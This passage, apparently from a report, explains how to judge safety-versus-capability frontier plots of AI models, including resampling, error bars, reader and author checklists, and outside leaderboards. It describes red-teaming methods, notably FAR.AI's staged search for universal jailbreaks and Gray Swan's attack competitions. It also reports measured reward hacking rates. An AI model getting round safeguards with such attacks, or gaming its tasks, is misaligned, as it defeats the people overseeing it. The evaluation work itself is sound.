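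Reversals are much more common if the researcher can choose the model and prompt after seeing the results. For 68% of the real differences, at least one tested combination gave a significant result in the opposite direction. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination gave a significant difference.

The 68% probably overstates what a careful developer could get away with. Each task had at least 90 combinations of model and prompt, and some of the models were ones few people would trust to judge safety, with only about a billion parameters. But when Baumann and colleagues kept only the seven best models, they could still produce a false alarm for about 70% of the hypotheses with no real difference. They had also removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed. Safety tests include borderline answers, so a judge's labels may be less reliable in those tests.

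Baumann and colleagues found that conclusions were least reliable when the result was close to the significance threshold. They recommend that researchers choose the models and prompts in advance, test several, and report every combination they tried. For a trade-off plot, a second judge is most useful for checking results where two models' safety scores are close.

### How often one model dominates another

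Redrawing a plot under other choices doesn't show how much of the result is luck in the selection of test prompts. A tester can estimate this with the bootstrap, which imitates new tests by resampling the old one. Suppose M and R each faced 300 harmful prompts and 500 K1 questions. The tester would:

1. draw 300 prompts at random from the 300, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all;
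2. draw 500 K1 questions in the same way;
3. recalculate both models' scores, using the same draws for both;
4. record whether R dominates M, and repeat the whole procedure 10,000 times.

R is at 8% on the safety axis and 88 on K1, while M is at 10% and 84. If the two models' results on individual prompts were unrelated, R would dominate M in about 80% of resamples. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results on each axis, the share would be about 90%. The K1 gap is fairly secure, and most of the doubt comes from the two-point safety gap, which is six prompts out of 300.

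The correlation matters because luck that both models share, such as a draw with many hard prompts, has little effect on the gap between them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference between models A and B as:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

To use this formula, or to resample both models together, a tester needs each model's result on every prompt. Two percentages from two reports are not enough. The calculation is easy. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for such comparisons and notes that every routine in it is decades old.

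The tester can also record how often M is on the frontier across resamples, but even a figure of 75% is weak evidence that M belongs there. If M and a single rival had identical scores and independent errors, each would dominate the other in about a quarter of resamples, so M would be on the frontier in about 75% of them without being any better than the rival.

In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ways of shortening the reasoning of Qwen3-8B. They plotted the share of 400 harmful prompts that each version handled safely against the length of its reasoning, not its capability. Two of the six versions were on the frontier: the original model and one whose reasoning was shortened by a method called TokenSkip. In their 10,000 resamples, the original stayed on the frontier 91.2% of the time and the TokenSkip version 99.8%, but the frontier consisted of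 exactly those two versions only 30.8% of the time.

Small differences in the published scores may explain this. A version called DPO had a safety score of 65.0%, one prompt below TokenSkip's 65.3%, so it could join the frontier if a resample put it slightly ahead. Another, L1-Max, averaged 505 tokens of reasoning against TokenSkip's 500, so a resample could put it on the frontier as the version with the shortest reasoning, despite its safety score of only 58.0%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that readers should treat the plotted frontier as an estimate. The results support placing TokenSkip on it but don't reliably rule out DPO.

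What the tester should resample depends on the claim:

- **Related prompts.** If a test disguises 60 harmful questions in 20 ways each, the 1,200 prompts are not independent, and the tester should draw whole questions with all their disguises. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ROM*, a study of how to stop needless reasoning, do this with repeated answers to the same problem. In one reading test where many questions shared a passage, Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error three times as large.
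- **Training methods.** To show that a method is good, the tester needs to resample training runs. *VampPrior Unleashed* (2026), which compares versions of a generative model, resamples 20 runs of each version. It recalculates the whole frontier each time, including the limits it uses to rescale the axes.
- **Judges.** Resampling prompts can't correct a judge's bias. In a simulation with Chatbot Arena data, Messing found that 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the right value only 78% of the time when the sample had 2,000 comparisons. More comparisons made the intervals narrower without moving them closer to the truth.

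Nor does resampling remove the advantage from picking the best of several checkpoints, because every resample starts from the same lucky scores.

New tests cost money, so it makes sense to run them where they could change the frontier. *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (2025) proposes retesting a point outside the frontier only if its chance of dominating a frontier point is neither very low nor very high. In the running example, the tester would retest M and R for safety before retesting S.

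### What error bars leave out

Some plots show uncertainty as a cross on each point, with one error bar for safety and one for capability. The crosses help, but readers can't tell from them how likely it is that one model dominates another. That likelihood depends on the differences between the two models on both axes at once, and the crosses don't show how strongly the models' results are correlated.

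Error bars may also mean different things on different plots. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026), Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, criticises AI companies because the error bars they draw usually extend one standard error each way. Such bars cover the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers treat them as nearly certain to cover it. A 95% interval is about twice as wide. He adds that many charts don't label their bars, and that the only report he had come across with 95% intervals was by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. His evidence is a collection of examples, not a systematic count, but it includes charts from several leading developers.

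In the running example, with 300 prompts per model, Q and R have these ranges:

| Model | Attack success rate | One standard error each way | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 4% | 2.9% to 5.1% | 1.8% to 6.2% |
| R | 8% | 6.4% to 9.6% | 4.9% to 11.1% |

The narrower bars leave a clear gap between the models, but the wider ones overlap. A direct test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.04 if the models' results are unrelated, and a smaller one if they are positively correlated. So the narrower bars make the evidence look stronger than it is, and the wider ones can lead a reader to dismiss a difference that is probably real.

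When two error bars of equal length just touch, the p-value for the difference between the scores depends on what the bars represent. If they are 95% intervals, the scores differ by 2 × 1.96 standard errors. The standard error of the difference is √2 times that of each score, so the difference is about 2.8 times its own standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.006. If the bars extend only one standard error in each direction, the difference is about 1.4 times its own standard error, and the p-value is about 0.16.

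Arawjo recommends labelled 95% intervals, which are a sensible way to show how precise each score is. He also suggests bars that fade towards the ends, so that readers don't treat the edge as a sharp boundary. A claim that one model dominates another still needs a direct comparison of the two.

A similar mistake is to compare two models' improvements by testing each model only against its own predecessor. If M's safety improvement over its previous version is statistically significant and R's is not, it doesn't follow that M improved more. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of how readily models give in to users, warns against comparing two effects by whether each is significant, and tests the difference between them instead.

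Some published intervals are narrower still, because the tester reran the same tasks and measured only the variation between runs. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at the command line, calculates its intervals this way, which makes its ranking look more certain than it is. Its intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing reanalysed the results and also counted the variation between tasks and between the programs that run the models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

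### Checklists

A reader can make most of these checks with the plot, its caption and public benchmark scores:

| Check for readers | Fault it catches |
|---|---|
| Replace the capability benchmark with others that have published scores for the same models | A benchmark that happens to favour M |
| Look for an over-refusal score beside the general capability score | A loss that the capability axis can't show |
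| List current models that score at least as high as M on capability but are not on the plot | A missing or outdated rival |
| See whether M is simply the safest or the most capable model plotted | A frontier claim that says nothing new |
| Read the scores off the axes and ignore distances, shading and lines | A gap or trade-off that comes from the drawing |
| Compare the tries, judge, filters and reasoning effort for M and its closest rivals | Easier conditions for M |
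| Check that customers can use the exact version tested, with both scores from the same configuration | A point that describes no available product |
| Find out what the error bars mean and how many prompts lie behind them | A lead that may be luck |
| Compare the wording of the claim with the models and scores plotted | "Best available" or "no cost" when the plot shows only frontier membership |

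Authors can do more, because they have the full results:

| Check for authors | Fault it prevents |
|---|---|
| Choose the benchmarks and their weights before testing, and publish every result | Selecting a favourable axis afterwards |
| State the rule for including models, and name the strongest ones it excludes | Leaving out a model that dominates M |
| Include a well-tuned simple baseline and, as the pruning survey advised, whole curves where methods are adjustable | Crediting a new method with what an old one could do |
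| Print the scores in a table, and add a linear version of any logarithmic chart | Misreadings of the scale |
| Choose the checkpoint on separate prompts, and report how many were compared and how much training runs varied | Mistaking a lucky checkpoint for a better model or method |
| Measure both scores on one configuration, and list the settings for every point | Mixed or unequal settings |
| Have people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each model | A judge that makes different mistakes about different models |
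| Publish the result for every prompt, and report how often M is dominated when the prompts are resampled | Treating a chance difference as dominance |
| Redraw the plot under every defensible combination of choices | A claim that depends on one arbitrary choice |

Authors who worry that publishing harmful prompts would help attackers can release numbered results without the prompts' text. Other researchers could still resample the results.

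Readers can't detect some faults unless the developer discloses them. They can't know about benchmarks the developer ran but never published, or how many checkpoints it compared, though a sensitivity curve can show how many a lead would survive. If the caption uses one name for two configurations, readers can't see that the safety score came from one and the capability score from the other. Without the models' answers, they can't tell whether the judge graded one model more harshly than another.

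Retesting the public version of M can expose some of this. If M's attack success rate under the settings in the caption is much higher than the plotted one, the version, the settings, the judge or luck must account for the gap, but the retest alone won't show which. Retesting also can't reveal an unpublished benchmark. Baumann and colleagues similarly conclude that once research with model labels is finished, outsiders can hardly distinguish a selected result from one that came from an honest first choice.

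## Plots made by outside evaluators under one protocol

Outside evaluators test every model on the chart themselves, with the same prompts, number of tries and judge. A developer making its own plot can pick a flattering benchmark, plot an old version of a rival, or copy a rival's score from a paper that used a different judge, but it can't do these things when outsiders make the plot. It also can't easily have an unreleased checkpoint plotted, because evaluators normally test the version customers can use.

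Safety tests by outside evaluators under one protocol were scarce until recently. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) observed that reporting was fairly standardised for the best-known capability tests but mostly not for safety evaluations. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that developers tended to compare a model's safeguards only with those of its predecessor.

An evaluator still has to decide what counts as safe, though, and evaluators have decided very differently.

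### Refusals and answers in one score

The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026 combines five tests. Four are public, including Scale Labs' FORTRESS, which tests safeguards against requests that threaten national security or public safety. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth, which checks whether a model still refuses when a request uses common adversarial techniques. The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. For now it leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right response depends more on judgement or context.

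For each type of harm, the index includes both harmful and harmless requests. If w is the weight on refusals, the score is:

safety score = w × share of harmful requests refused + (1 − w) × share of harmless requests answered

The weight on refusals is more than half, but its exact size can change which model scores higher. Suppose model X refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model Y refuses 85% and answers 95%. If the weight is two thirds, Y leads by 88.3 to 86.7. If it is three quarters, X leads by 88.8 to 87.5. The separate chart of plain refusal rates helps because it shows how much of a model's score comes from refusing.

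Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the developer's own interface, but runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers. This is meant to imitate a motivated attacker, who could also leave the classifiers out, and it is sensible for measuring misuse. However, a customer who uses a filtered, hosted version of an open-weight model may get a safer product than the version scored in the index.

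Artificial Analysis also distinguishes refusals by the model from blocks by the provider's interface. Suppose a model refuses 70% of harmful requests and the interface blocks 80% of the rest. The combined refusal rate is 70 + 0.8 × 30 = 94%, the same as for a model that refuses 94% on its own. The two models would appear at the same position on the safety axis, but the first would refuse only 70% of harmful requests if someone used it without the interface's filter.

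### Break rates and the cost of a jailbreak

Gray Swan doesn't combine its results into one headline score. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker has reports on 78 models and 17 benchmarks, but not every model has taken every test. The chemical and biological benchmarks cover 54 models each, and the one for reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task, covers 20. These are results for three models from November 2026:

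| Model | Chemical misuse, chance of a break per attempt | Biological misuse, chance of a break per attempt | Reward hacking, share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

These models rank in the same order on all three tests, so the choice of test would change the size of the gap but not which model looks safest. Gemini 4 Neon's rate is about twice GPT-6.2 Astra's on biological misuse and ten times as high on reward hacking.

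Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this means outsiders can't check whether each request is really harmful, the way Chouldechova and colleagues did with a public set. Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions in which people try to break models without knowing which ones they are. In a competition that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The attackers could adapt to each model's answers, unlike a fixed list of prompts.

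FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, asks how hard it is to find an attack that works reliably. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,500 attacks from 67 common techniques. A program made 1,000 of the attacks by combining techniques at random, and an experienced attacker chose the combinations for the other 500. The testers then narrowed the attacks down separately for each model and each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

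1. They tried each attack on eight harmful requests and kept it if it succeeded on at least half.
2. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 other requests, again requiring success on at least half.
3. They ran the survivors on all 72 requests for that area. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
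|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The gap between the top two models and the others is far too large to be chance. But finding no jailbreak in 1,000 random attacks doesn't prove that none exists, since the 95% interval still allows up to about 0.4% of such attacks to work. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

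The cost in dollars is easy to understand, but it probably depends partly on what the provider charges for using the model. If so, a price cut would make a model look easier to break even if its safeguards stayed the same. Timm and colleagues report that other ways of estimating the cost change the amounts but not the ranking.

The leaderboard has no capability axis and doesn't measure over-refusal, so a program that refused everything would tie for first. The results are therefore good evidence about resistance to these attacks, but they don't show how much less useful the stronger safeguards make the models for ordinary users.

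### When capability counts as danger

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ranks models on capability and risk separately. According to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, published in late 2025, its dashboard had two capability leaderboards, one for text and one for vision, and a third leaderboard for risk. The risk score was the average of six tests, with lower scores being safer. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest risk score, 33.6. Gemini 3 Pro came first on both capability leaderboards but ninth on risk.

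Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro would both be on the Pareto frontier in a plot of the text scores against the risk scores. Claude Opus 4.5 would be there as the safest model and Gemini 3 Pro as the most capable, even though Gemini 3 Pro ranks ninth on risk.

One of the six risk tests measures overconfidence by comparing a model's stated confidence with its accuracy on hard academic questions. Suppose a model always states 90% confidence. If its accuracy rises from 20% to 40%, the gap shrinks from 70 points to 50, and its risk score improves even though its stated confidence hasn't changed. This part of the score can therefore reward capability, a problem that Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The other five tests measure things such as resistance to jailbreaks and the tendency to lie under pressure.

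Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, does put capability and safety together. Its monitoring report for the third quarter of 2025 covers models from 15 developers and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. It defines a *Risk Pareto Frontier* as the set of models for which no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. If K is capability and S is safety, model X is on this frontier unless some model Y has:

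K(Y) > K(X) and S(Y) < S(X)

This frontier contains the most worrying combinations of safety and capability, whereas an ordinary Pareto frontier contains the best available ones. The reversal makes sense because many of the capability tests measure dangerous knowledge and skills, such as exploiting software vulnerabilities. A model that has those skills and helps anyone who asks is more dangerous than one that has them but refuses.

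In the running example, S is the most capable and least safe of the five models, with a K1 score of 90 and an attack success rate of 20%. No other model can be on the Risk Pareto Frontier while S is on the plot. S is also on the ordinary frontier, because no model is more capable, so describing it as "on the Pareto frontier" could be praise or a warning. Barring ties, the most capable model is always on both frontiers.

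Leaving models out also has the opposite effect. Removing S from the K1 plot puts both R and M on the Risk Pareto Frontier, because R becomes the most capable model and M is less safe than R, the only model more capable than M. A developer that wants its model off this frontier therefore benefits from including a more capable, less safe rival.

Concordia AI found that most models on the frontier were reasoning models, which were much more capable than other models but about equally safe. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk scores, while Grok's loss-of-control risk had risen sharply. The evaluation covered models from 2025, so its results are a poor guide to the products now on sale.

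A newer dashboard goes further and can mark a model down for being more capable. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, tested 18 models on items from 19 public benchmarks. They combined a model's safety score s with its capability score c, both out of 100:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

The user sets w with a slider, which makes the choice of weight visible. At w = 0 only safety counts, and at w = 1 only a lack of capability does. Suppose one invented model has s = 80 and c = 60, and another has s = 60 and c = 20. The first leads 80 to 60 at w = 0 but trails 57 to 69 at w = 0.5, and the order changes at a weight of about 0.29. The right weight depends on the user, since someone worried about worst-case misuse wants something different from the score than someone choosing an office assistant.

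### How far the evaluators agree

F5 and FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 within a few weeks of each other. F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 entered F5's ranking at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. FAR.AI also ranked Claude Fable 5 above Grok 4.5. Claude Fable 5 was first on both security and capability in F5's tests, so it would be the only model on the frontier in a plot of F5's scores, barring ties.

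Other comparisons involve different versions of each company's models:

| Evaluator | Date | Result, safest first |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 first, Gemini 3 Pro ninth |
| Timm and colleagues (FAR.AI) | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied, then Gemini 3.1 Pro, then Grok 4.5 |
| F5 | August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 first, Grok 4.5 last |
| Emmerson and colleagues | September 2026 | Anthropic 73.5, OpenAI 67.5, xAI 59.6, Google 50.9 |
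| Gray Swan, chemical misuse | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, then GPT-6.2 Sol, then Gemini 4 Neon |

In every result here that allows the comparison, Anthropic's or OpenAI's models come out safer than Google's or xAI's. Two evaluators who ranked four companies at random would agree on the top two one time in six, so a single match would be weak evidence. The repeated pattern is stronger evidence, but the results aren't entirely independent because evaluators sometimes use the same tests, as the Center for AI Safety and Concordia AI do with MASK, a test of honesty.

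The order of Google and xAI is less clear. FAR.AI found Gemini 3.1 Pro harder to break than Grok 4.5, while Emmerson and colleagues give xAI a higher score than Google. Their index also covers manipulation and loss of control, which FAR.AI didn't test, but that can't explain the whole disagreement, because xAI also leads Google in the areas both evaluations cover, by 65.4 to 60.9 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and by 71.2 to 52.3 on cyberattacks. Its cyberattack score is also higher than OpenAI's 67.9, yet cyber was the area where FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 cheapest to break, at $24.

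Differences in model versions may explain some of this, because Emmerson and colleagues' figures summarise several models per company. The strength of the attacks probably matters too. Emmerson and colleagues reworded requests or placed them in simulated work situations, whereas FAR.AI combined techniques designed to defeat safeguards. A model could handle reworded requests well and still have little defence against a determined attacker.

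The two scores also treat partial success differently. Suppose 1,000 attacks on one model each succeed on 40% of requests. The average success rate is 40%, but none of the attacks is a universal jailbreak. On another model, 60 attacks succeed on 90% of requests and the other 940 on only 5%. That model has 60 universal jailbreaks but an average success rate of about 10%. The first model looks less safe by average success rate but safer by number of universal jailbreaks. Both measures are reasonable, because the average describes what happens across many attacks and the count describes what an attacker can do after finding one that works.

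A single evaluator can rank the same models differently on different tests. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied one protocol to six models. GPT-5.2 did consistently well, but the other models' results varied across ordinary benchmarks, attacks, multilingual tests and tests of regulatory compliance. This fits the finding by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues that strict refusal, truthfulness and the handling of context are largely separate qualities.

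### What one protocol leaves in place

Outside evaluators still choose the benchmarks and weights, and their choices can change the result as much as a developer's can. Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard lets users replace each item's average score with its worst score across rewordings and situations. This lowered models' scores by 14 to 37 points and changed their ranking. Making such choices visible doesn't ensure that readers understand them. In a survey of 21 people who had tried the dashboard, 20 felt they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it didn't represent.

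The capability axis also changes over time. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and other once-standard tests as "legacy" evaluations, outside its current Intelligence Index. Replacing easy tests is sensible, but a plot shouldn't mix scores from different versions of the index. Emmerson and colleagues take their capability scores from this index, and Gray Swan also uses scores from Artificial Analysis. A weakness in the company's tests could therefore affect several evaluators' charts, and those charts could still agree with each other.

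A judge still makes errors when it scores every model. FAR.AI used GPT-5.4-mini as its judge, and Timm and colleagues checked its decisions against human labels for 600 answers. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of unsuccessful attacks and missed 23.6% of successful ones. It missed similar shares for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%), so its errors probably don't explain why Gemini did better than Grok. The samples from Claude and GPT models contained almost no successful attacks, too few to estimate what share the judge would miss on those models.

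The settings may also differ between models. FAR.AI's announcement describes "identical conditions", but the technical report lists exceptions. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used medium reasoning effort in the first round of tests, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 used high effort throughout. FAR.AI would have retested any promising attack on the first two models at high effort. Medium effort seems unlikely to have helped them, since more reasoning usually makes an attack easier to recognise, but the first round would have missed an attack that works only at high effort. Response length limits also differed, from 8,192 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 128,000 for the two strongest models. Fewer than 0.1% of cases under the shorter limit showed possible cut-offs.

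Attackers can also be better prepared for some models than for others. Scale Labs acknowledges that its testers' attacks could be more effective on models they knew well. To reduce this problem, they practised on three commercial products that weren't in the ranking. FAR.AI's expert didn't tailor attacks to any one model, but chose techniques partly from past experience, which may have been more with some companies' models than with others'.

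Evaluators can't test models that developers keep to themselves, and they can't always afford to test every public one. Running all of FAR.AI's attacks on all 360 requests would take 540,000 conversations per model, so the testers narrowed the attacks down in stages and included only four models in their main comparison. Choosing test questions more carefully could help. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten questions, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, were enough to estimate scores on several safety benchmarks, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. They also showed that the same statistical method can detect when a provider has changed the model behind an interface, so an evaluator could check whether an old result still applies. The method wouldn't cut the cost of jailbreak testing as much, because finding a new attack is a different task from estimating a score.

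Many evaluators also have ties to the companies they assess. Artificial Analysis launched its index alongside a classification of risks developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft, both of which make AI models. Gray Swan and Scale, whose FORTRESS test is part of the index, are also partners. Concordia AI wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Z.AI, a Chinese developer, and held a workshop with FAR.AI (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Gray Swan has published test results for a version of Nemotron that carries the name of Gray Swan's own Cygnet line.

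These ties don't show that any result is biased. Evaluators need access to models and advice from people who understand them. Gray Swan ranked NVIDIA's Nemotron as the easiest model to break in its November competition despite their partnership. Gray Swan also publishes an independence policy. The risk of bias is probably greater in choosing what to test than in scoring, because a partner can influence which harms an index covers without changing any model's score. An evaluator can reduce that risk by saying who paid for the work, which companies helped choose the tests, and whether any of them could see or challenge the results before publication. FAR.AI, for instance, discloses that it showed companies an unredacted report in advance so they could correct factual errors.
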